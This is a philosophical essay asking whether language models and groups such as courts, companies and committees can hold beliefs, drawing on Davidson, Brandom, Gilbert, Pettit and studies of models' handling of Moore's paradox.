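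Davidson agreed that if the computer's replies are in perfect English and show a good knowledge of the world, somebody's knowledge must be behind them. But it might be the programmer's. She may have connected the words with things herself and given the computer only connections between words. The interrogator can tell that the computer puts words together correctly, but not whether it means anything by them, because he can't see how its words are connected with the things he would use them to talk about.

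So we should let the interrogator see the computer and watch how it responds to things that he can see too. Davidson thought that even this might not be enough. Imagine a man who has never met a dog but has met many cogs, creatures of another kind that look exactly like dogs. He calls them "dogs". When he finally sees a dog, he says "that's a dog", but he is wrong, because his word means cog. He is now disposed to say the same things as us, and only his history is different. Davidson held that a computer with no past experience of dogs likewise can't mean dog by "dog", even if it says "that's a dog" whenever there is one in front of it.

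The first argument is about evidence, and a computer could pass or fail the test whether or not it had thoughts. The second matters more here because it is about what it takes to mean something. Davidson said a thought about squid must somehow trace back to squid. A model's use of the word "squid" does trace back to squid, through people who caught them and wrote about them. Nora's use of "Napoleon" traces back to Napoleon in much the same way.

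But Nora has met plenty of men, hats and horses, and she can think of Napoleon in terms of these, whereas a model trained only on text has borrowed every word it uses. Davidson thought that understanding a language requires many connections between its words and one's own experiences. Plausibly, nobody can borrow all of their words, but he supported this mainly by appealing to intuitions about particular cases, and he admitted it was unclear exactly what kind of history is needed.

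He did not rule out thought in computers. He wrote that discovering Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. He also thought it made most sense to treat thinking as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

Even if a model's words refer to dogs and squid, what it says about them may be unreliable. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. Poibeau therefore wants to discuss commitment and accountability instead of reference.

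### Cameras, tools and memory

Many language models can now also take in images, run programs, search the web and keep notes from one conversation to the next. These additions answer some of the objections better than others.

Nora can hold an apple up to her phone's camera and ask a model what it is. She and the model are then responding to the same apple, as Davidson's interrogator wanted. The model's history also differs from that of a text-only model, because light from real apples produced the photographs in its training data. Arai and Tsugawa note that this difference matters for Brandom's account too. His "strong" inferentialism allows perception to contribute to the role of a word like "red", whereas "hyper-inferentialism" counts only inferences from one claim to another. They think that a model trained on text alone fits only the second view, but one trained on images as well might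 fit the first.

Tools give a model another way of being wrong. If it runs a program it has written and gets an error message, the program has failed, whether or not anybody likes the answer. This helps answer the worry that the only standard for a model is people's approval. The error message doesn't show that the model recognises a mistake as a mistake, which Davidson would require, but as we have seen, he gave no good reason to require this of every believer.

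Memory is relevant to Muhammad's complaint. If the model kept a record, Nora could tell it, "On Monday you said that this coin was copper", and it would have to defend the claim or take it back. But the record is usually text that the model rereads, and somebody could delete it or add a claim the model never made. So the model may be well informed about what it said without being bound by it. A new employee who reads her predecessor's letters is in a similar position, although she may still have to honour the promises in them.

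### "It's raining, but I don't believe it"

To answer for a claim as her own, a speaker probably has to understand that it expresses what she believes. This requires the concept of belief, which includes a grasp of the difference between what someone believes and what is true. Davidson held that every believer must have this concept. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2025 article, "Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact".

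A later study tested whether models understand how saying something is connected with believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by saying so, and then denies that she believes it.

In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues, in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences: four Qwen3.5 models, four K2-Horizon models, three Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote 200 sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said each one, and asked whether it made sense. The models also judged ordinary sentences ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and contradictions ("The side gate is closed,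 but it isn't").

Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between, as people do. When they reasoned before answering, Qwen and Haiku rejected Moore's sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time. Rewording the sentences generally made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising familiar wording.

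The researchers then changed the situation but kept the sentence the same. Robin's teacher asks her to read out a line from a worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and to add a comment. Robin reads it and says, "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because she isn't claiming that the gate is closed. For comparison, the models also judged an ordinary sentence in the classroom, and a sentence of Moore's kind whose first half wasn't on the worksheet: "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom.

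| Sentence | After reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence, nothing read aloud | −4 | +10 |

The models therefore distinguished quite well between asserting something and reading it out. Zheng and colleagues doubted that the models did this by reasoning about what Robin believed, and tested this with two more tasks. In one, they described 12 situations and asked the models how likely Robin was to say various things in each. In the other, they told the models what Robin had said and asked which situation she was probably in. If Robin would never make a remark in some situation, a model told that she made it should rule that situation out.

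The models' answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. Most of the models indicated that she would say it was unsafe and would not say, "It's safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that she had said this, they treated it as a sign that she might be in that situation. Of the situations in which a model had ruled the sentence out, it treated between 2 and 34 per cent as possible once told that she had said it, depending on the model family. After reasoning, this rose to between 27 and 58 per cent.

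Some of this mismatch may come from the way the researchers measured it. They counted probabilities below a cut-off as zero, and the cut-off ranged from 4 to 15 per cent depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say Moore's sentence 3 per cent of the time on the skywalk, 10 per cent of the time in the classroom, and never anywhere else. If the two situations are equally likely to begin with, the chance that she is on the skywalk after we hear the sentence is 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The researchers would count a model that gave these answers as inconsistent. They didn't give people these two tasks, so we also don't know how people would do.

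The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they were applying a rule. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning. In the skywalk case, where the sentence arguably makes sense, Haiku always brought up the rule that asserting something implies believing it, and about half the time it rejected the sentence for that reason. Zheng and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Mentioning Moore also doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of belief, since a philosophy student who has the concept might mention him too.

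Even if the models had failed completely, that would not show that they had no beliefs. A two-year-old can believe that her ball is under the bed without understanding Moore's sentence.

### Does the model infer anything?

When the model took back its claim about the coin, it seemed to reason that copper isn't magnetic, so the coin isn't copper. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, suspect that it did not reason this way. They argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when the smell of a dish reminds someone of being ill.

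They distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and gets sick because there was poison on it. Afterwards the smell makes him feel ill, and telling him that the fish wasn't to blame doesn't help. He can lose the association only if he smells lutefisk repeatedly without getting sick, or comes to link the smell with something pleasant. An inference, by contrast, can change when someone offers a reason.

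Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways we can change what a model does. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", further training on ordinary text will weaken the link, just as the smell loses its effect. Training on human ratings attaches a reward or a penalty to a response. Adjusting the setting that makes a model's answers more or less random is like putting electrodes in someone's brain, and shows nothing about how the model was thinking before.

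That leaves conversation. If we tell a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it will stop saying that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and this looks like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it is. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. To respond to a reason, one must come to believe it.
2. If a model has beliefs, its weights store them.
3. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
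4. So a model can't respond to reasons that it gets in conversation.

The second step is the weak one. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to store anything new for more than a few minutes, but he can follow an argument while it lasts, and we would say that he believed its premises. Something in his brain changes while he listens, but a model's activations also change during a conversation. If those activations can hold a belief for the length of the conversation, the model may be responding to reasons after all.

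Gottlieb and colleagues also note that a model shown the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 can work out that 9 goes with 4. They grant that this doesn't look much like association. By their own test it shouldn't count as association, unless we have already decided that only the weights can contain beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about how far association and inference exclude each other. Cameron Buckner thinks that the simplest inferences are a refined kind of association. His example is a group of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack those stuck in sand.

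### Who else would fail?

Sambrotta holds that we can't tell from a speaker's output, however good, whether the speaker takes part in the practice of giving reasons. We have to ask whether the speaker can take on commitments and answer for them. We should check whom else this standard rules out before we use it to exclude models.

If answering for a claim means being able to defend it or withdraw it for a reason, most two-year-olds can't do it. They say that the ball is under the bed and have nothing to add when someone asks how they know. Language models do much better, at least on the surface.

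We could instead say that a speaker is answerable if other people treat her as answerable. Parents treat toddlers this way long before the toddlers understand it. Plenty of people also argue with language models, point out their mistakes and stop trusting them on subjects they have been wrong about, so both toddlers and models would count as answerable. But a prince whose courtiers agree with everything he says would not count, even though he is wrong if he says that his horse is in the stable when it is in the field. His nurse may have corrected him when he was learning to talk, but it would be odd if he needed that in order to be wrong about his horse now.

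The sceptic might reply that toddlers already grasp part of the practice and are learning the rest. Some philosophers have suggested that models are in a similar position and make "proto-assertions". Sambrotta rejects the comparison on the grounds that a learner is partly sensitive to the norms of inference, while a model is sensitive only to statistical norms. But this assumes what the standard was supposed to help us find out. If toddlers count instead because they will grow up to be full members of the practice, then whether a girl believes something today depends on what happens to her later, which can't be right.

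Sambrotta calls what models produce "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but commit nobody to anything, and thinks users treat them as assertions in a kind of make-believe. This may be true of someone who chats to an AI companion for fun. It doesn't fit Nora so well, because people don't usually act on make-believe outside the game, and she really did buy the coin.

Still, the sceptic is partly right. Nora's flatmate can lose her trust, owe her an apology or pay her back, and he has his own reasons to avoid all this. She can stop trusting the model, but it isn't clear that the model has anything to lose. This is a good reason not to let a model take the blame for a decision, as Muhammad also concludes, but a weaker reason to deny that models have beliefs. A dog can't owe anyone an apology either, and Brandom came to accept that a dog may believe its master is home.

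## Can a court, a company or a committee hold a belief?

A company that says something false can owe an apology, pay damages or go bankrupt, so it can answer for its claims in ways that a language model can't. We also blame organisations for acting on what they knew. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of the Bush administration's invasion of Iraq. If the administration is responsible for invading illegitimately, it matters whether it knew, or should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But an administration can know this only if it can believe things.

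### Who believes it when a group does?

The simplest answer is that a group believes something when all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected with the example of a college whose Food Committee and Library Committee have the same members. Most of them think the students eat too much starch, and they all know this about each other. The Food Committee has met and formed the same view, while the Library Committee has no view about starch. The members' opinions can't explain this difference, because both committees have the same members.

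Gilbert explained group belief by joint commitment. The members of the Food Committee have jointly committed to upholding the view as a body, so a member who says on the committee's behalf that the starch is fine lets the others down, whatever she privately thinks. Gilbert concluded that a group can believe something even if every member believes the opposite.

Christian List and Philip Pettit think an organisation has beliefs if it has states that represent the world, other states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. Deborah Tollefsen's view is closer to Dennett's and Davidson's. She thinks that when we attribute beliefs to organisations, we pick out real patterns in what they do.

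These accounts can conflict. Suppose a toy company's engineers tell its directors that the paint on its toys contains lead. The directors agree to uphold the view that the paint is harmless, and the company tells its customers so. It also removes its toys from the staff nursery and sets money aside for lawsuits. If most of the staff have never heard about the lead, the simplest account implies that the company doesn't believe the paint contains lead. Gilbert's account seems to imply that the company believes the paint is harmless, in which case it isn't lying to its customers. List, Pettit and Tollefsen can say that the company believes the paint contains lead, since this explains why it removed the toys and set money aside.

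Gilbert could reply that the directors committed themselves only to *saying* that the paint is harmless. That seems right, but our evidence for it is what the company does when no customer is looking, and the other two accounts rely on the same evidence.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, doubts that any single account of group belief is correct. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about most Russians, while "In 1917, Russia believed Germany's demands would be less severe" is about a few diplomats. Even when we know whose opinions count, we may not know how many of those people must agree, or whether to count their conclusions or their reasons. Pettigrew concludes that we should stop attributing beliefs to groups, because listeners who misunderstand such a sentence can form false beliefs even if the speaker is honest. This is good advice for historians,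 but even if "believes" is ambiguous, groups can still have beliefs in some sense of the word. The most interesting sense is the one in which a group's view can differ from its members' views.

### Three judges and a staircase

Suppose Nora falls on the stairs outside her flat and sues her landlord. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a duty to repair the stairs and breached it. Three judges hear the case:

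| | Was there a duty? | Was it breached? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Abbott | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on all three questions, it will say that the landlord had a duty, that he breached it, and that he isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

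Perhaps nothing has gone wrong. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) imagines a television station asking three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. One would drop *Game of Thrones*, another would drop *Mad Men*, and the third would keep both. So two of the three want the diving, but each programme also has two viewers who want to keep it. Nobody is confused, because each majority is a different pair of viewers, and we could say the same about the judges.

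Unlike the three viewers, the court has a job to do. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups with purposes are bound to resolve the dilemma by imposing "the discipline of reason" on the group as a whole. If the viewers bought the television station, they would have to do the same, because they couldn't broadcast three programmes in two slots.

A court that has to defend its judgements, and to reach later ones in the light of earlier ones, can't treat each question separately. It could decide whether the landlord pays by counting only the last column, much as a jury often announces a verdict without giving reasons. But Nora will want to know why she lost. The court can't tell her that there was no duty, or that there was no breach, because most of the judges think there was a duty and most think there was a breach. And if her flatmate falls on the same stairs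 a week later, his lawyer will quote whatever the court said about the duty.

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit describes a choice between two ways of voting. Each judge can reason her way to a verdict, and the court then counts the verdicts. Or the judges can vote on the premises and let the result settle the verdict. The second way gives the court reasons that support its decision, but the court then finds the landlord liable against the opinion of two of its three judges.

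### A procedure for staying consistent

One way to keep a group consistent is the sequential priority rule. The group takes questions in order and votes on a question only if its earlier answers haven't already settled it. This works, but the outcome depends on the order:

| The court votes on | What its answers settle | What the court holds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty, then breach | He is liable | Duty, breach, liability |
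| Duty, then liability | There was no breach | Duty, no breach, no liability |
| Breach, then liability | There was no duty | No duty, breach, no liability |

The judges' opinions are the same in every row. To find out whether the court thinks there was a breach, we need to know what else the court has decided, and in what order, as well as what the judges think about the breach. In this sense the court has its own network of judgements, although the judges' actions still produce each one.

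The rule is also rigid. When Nora notices that two of her beliefs imply something incredible, she may give up one of them, but a court that follows the rule has to accept the incredible conclusion. Townsend explains that Pettit therefore prefers a straw vote, in which the judges first vote on everything without binding the court. If the answers conflict, they vote again on which one to change, and might decide that the evidence for a breach was weaker than they had thought.

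With two premises, at least one of the three judges must agree with a court that finds the landlord liable. Each premise needs a majority, so at most one judge can reject it, which leaves at least one judge who accepts both. With three premises, the court can reach a verdict that every judge rejects. O'Madagain's *Can Groups have Concepts?* describes a murder trial in which the prosecution must prove that the defendant caused a death, did so intentionally and acted with malice. Each judge doubts a different one of these claims, so every judge would acquit. But two of the three judges accept each claim, so a court that votes on the claims separately convicts.

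This looks like a reason not to let courts work this way, but a group can also do better than its members. In one of Pettigrew's examples, 100 people watch a machine perform 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each person thinks exactly one test failed, and each picks a different one. Nobody therefore believes the batch is safe, although for any given test, 99 people believe the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks the group believes the batch is safe.

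A calculation shows why that might be sensible. Suppose each person has a 99 per cent chance of reading any one test correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that one person reads all 100 tests correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, whereas the majority is almost certain to be right about all of them. The group has good grounds for a conclusion that no member has reached alone, although a member who learned how the others had voted could reach it too.

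Townsend's main objection is about how such a group gets started. If the *court* adopts a procedure for reasoning together, it must already be an agent. If the judges adopt it, Townsend doubts that they can intend to, because each would be agreeing to act as part of the machinery of someone else's mind. But people often agree to be bound by decisions they may think are wrong. A footballer accepts that the referee's decision will stand, and Judge Bell can agree in advance to sign a ruling she voted against and still be an agent when she signs it.

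Townsend tentatively suggests that other people's recognition also helps make a group an agent. This fits courts well, since a court's rulings would hardly be rulings if nobody outside treated them as binding. But a secret society can argue, keep minutes and carry out plans without outsiders knowing it exists, so the suggestion fits it badly.

### Does the court have its own concept of murder?

If beliefs have concepts as parts, a court that believes the defendant is guilty of murder needs the concept MURDER. According to O'Madagain, the philosopher Robert Rupert thinks this counts against group beliefs. Rupert holds that the best scientific theories of concepts explain them partly by perception or other features that only individuals have. Groups don't see or hear, so on this view they have no concepts, which makes it doubtful that they have beliefs.

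O'Madagain replies that perception isn't essential to the idea of a concept. Inferentialists define concepts without it, and even if they are mistaken, their view isn't absurd. Theories of concepts agree only that concepts determine what the parts of a belief mean. So a group has concepts if facts about the group determine what the words in its judgements mean.

We might think that the court can simply borrow whatever each judge means by "murder". O'Madagain argues that it is not enough for the judges to mean the same thing by coincidence. Each commits herself to the ruling partly because the others do, and she can't do this unless she knows that they are all committing themselves to the same claim. He therefore turns to the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions. A sentence has a certain meaning in a group if three conditions hold:

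1. Members say the sentence only when what it means is so, and believe what it means when another member says it.
2. They do this because they expect the others to do the same.
3. All of this is common knowledge among them.

Davidson argued that communication doesn't need conventions. When Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, calls a guest "the very pineapple of politeness", her hearers know that she means "pinnacle", although nobody uses the word that way. O'Madagain accepts this, but notes that she doesn't realise her hearers use the word differently. Her hearers can still understand her, but this mistake would prevent her and them from knowingly committing themselves to the same claim.

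O'Madagain's best example of a concept that belongs to a group is METRE. Since 1983, a metre has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. He says the International Bureau of Weights and Measures considers whether a new standard would be precise, continuous with the old one and easy to reproduce around the world. A new definition needs a majority, though the votes have always been unanimous. In principle, each third of the voters could reject a proposal for a different reason, as in the murder trial, and a group that voted on each criterion separately would still adopt it.

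Suppose two physicists disagree about whether a metre is longer than the distance light travels in 1/300,000,000 of a second. It is, by about 0.7 millimetres. They settle the question by deferring to the Bureau, much as Nora defers to botanists about elms. Their deference ends with a vote, whose result needn't match what any voter thought best, whereas Fodor thought that such deference must end with an individual expert who doesn't defer to anyone.

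This shows that a group can give a word a meaning that none of its members would have chosen, but not that a group could have METRE without relying on its members' other concepts. The definition uses LIGHT, VACUUM and SECOND, which the voters understood before they met. O'Madagain even allows that the convention might cover only one sentence, such as "the defendant is guilty of murder". Most holists would deny that someone could understand that sentence if it were their whole language. A one-sentence convention is enough for the judges only because each of them also knows what defendants, guilt and killing are.

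### Commitments without a mind

Some followers of Brandom think we can attribute beliefs to groups without finding any mental states in them. On their view, when we say that the toy company believes its paint is harmless, we are describing what it has committed itself to and what others may hold it to.

Similarly, a company can owe a bank a million pounds although none of its employees owes the bank anything. The debt exists because of what people have signed and how they treat each other, but it isn't a thought in anyone's head. If a belief is a status of this kind, the company doesn't need a mind to hold a belief.

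On this view, companies are better candidates for holding beliefs than dogs or toddlers, since companies can publish their reasons and withdraw a claim. *How to tell if a group is an agent* likewise argues that in practice we can establish that a group is an agent only through our dealings with it, such as contracts.

But we also use beliefs to explain what a believer does. The company's public commitment to the claim that the paint is harmless doesn't explain why it removed the toys from the nursery. An inferentialist could say that the company's actions also commit it to the claim that the paint contains lead, so its commitments conflict. That is a fair description of a hypocrite, but it makes "commitment" cover both what the company must answer for and what guides its behaviour. The analogy with a debt supports only the first, because a firm that forgets a debt still owes the money even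 if the debt has no effect on what the firm does.

### Do groups believe or only accept?

K. Brad Wray and others have argued that groups never believe anything and only accept claims for their purposes, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Belief doesn't seem to be under our direct control. If someone offers Nora a thousand pounds to believe that the stairs are safe, she can't do it just by deciding to. A board of directors could simply decide to pass a resolution that they are safe, so whatever it formed by doing that can't be a belief.

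The same inferentialists have a good answer. A group makes up its mind through its members' actions, such as voting, and a person can vote for money. No such action comes between Nora's evidence and her belief. So a group can break the rules of belief more blatantly than a person can, but the rules still apply to it. If the stairs collapse, the board was wrong, and if it ignored an engineer's report, it should not have concluded what it did. A lawyer who defends a guilty client as though he were innocent has made neither mistake.

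Groups themselves also distinguish between accepting a claim and believing it. A company may assume for next year's budget that sales will rise by 3 per cent, yet find that they will probably fall. If a group could only accept claims, it would be hard to say how the assumption differs from the finding. We can say that the company accepts the assumption for the budget and believes the finding, as long as it relies on the finding in the rest of its business.

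Overgaard and Salice (2021) raise a different objection in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. They argue that a state is a belief only if whoever has it is disposed to judge consciously that it is so. Nora has this disposition about the milk even while she is asleep. If there is no group consciousness, a court never has it, so courts don't literally believe things.

A defender of group belief could reply that the relevant access is the ability to use and report one's beliefs, which a court has. Overgaard and Salice anticipate a reply that distinguishes kinds of consciousness, and they reject it. If they are right, no amount of consistency or reasoning will make a court a believer. Their requirement is separate from those Davidson and Brandom defended, so a court could have all the connected judgements a holist requires and still not meet it.

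### How could a committee have its first belief?

Suppose Nora and nine neighbours form a committee to look after the square. At its first meeting, it resolves that the old oak is dangerous. In 2014, the philosopher Arto Laitinen pointed out that groups like this face what he called the problem of the first belief:

1. A group believes only what it has adopted by its own procedure.
2. It adopts these claims one at a time.
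3. Nobody can have one belief without having many others.
4. So when the committee has passed its first resolution, it doesn't yet believe anything.

A child faces a similar difficulty, and Sellars answered that she acquires habits first and a whole group of concepts later. Perhaps the committee's resolutions also become beliefs together once there are enough of them. But the committee would then have to resolve that oaks are trees, that branches are heavy and that heavy things fall. Committees don't vote on such things, so this one might never have a belief.

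We could give up the third step and treat a belief as any state that represents the world and guides action. The committee's resolution would then count as a belief, because it leads the committee to fence off the oak and call a tree surgeon. This fits List and Pettit's definition of belief, but it makes the committee a believer in the same way as a thermostat. It also doesn't explain how the committee could answer a neighbour who asks why the oak is dangerous, since the committee would need something besides the resolution to appeal to.

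Another suggestion is that the resolution gets its content from the public language in which the secretary writes it down. The word "oak" means oak even if the committee has passed few resolutions. This explains how other people can understand the resolution, but not how the committee can. The word "assassinated" also had a public meaning when Mrs. T said that McKinley was assassinated, but almost nobody thinks she believed it. Laitinen compares such a group to a pawn in chess, which has a role in the game but isn't a player.

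The committee might instead inherit its other beliefs from its members. All ten neighbours believe that branches fall, and they know this about each other, so the committee would believe it too. But then the Library Committee would believe that students eat too much starch, which Gilbert's example was meant to rule out. To avoid this, a group could inherit only its members' beliefs about what words mean. The Library Committee would then know what starch is but have no opinion about how much students should eat. This requires separating beliefs about meaning from beliefs about the world, and Quine argued that nobody has managed to explain that distinction.

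It seems better to ask which of its members' beliefs a group relies on. When the neighbours discuss the oak, they take for granted that branches fall and that falling branches hurt people. If someone asks the chair for the committee's reasons, she can mention these beliefs without calling a vote. They are part of how the committee reached its view, so it is natural to count them among its beliefs. The Library Committee doesn't rely on any belief about starch when it orders books, though it might if it began to plan a café.

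This solution gives up the first step, and it limits how independent a group's mind can be of its members. A court can convict someone whom every judge would acquit, but only because the judges share many beliefs about deaths, knives and witnesses that no court has voted on. No voting procedure could supply these beliefs if the members didn't already share them.
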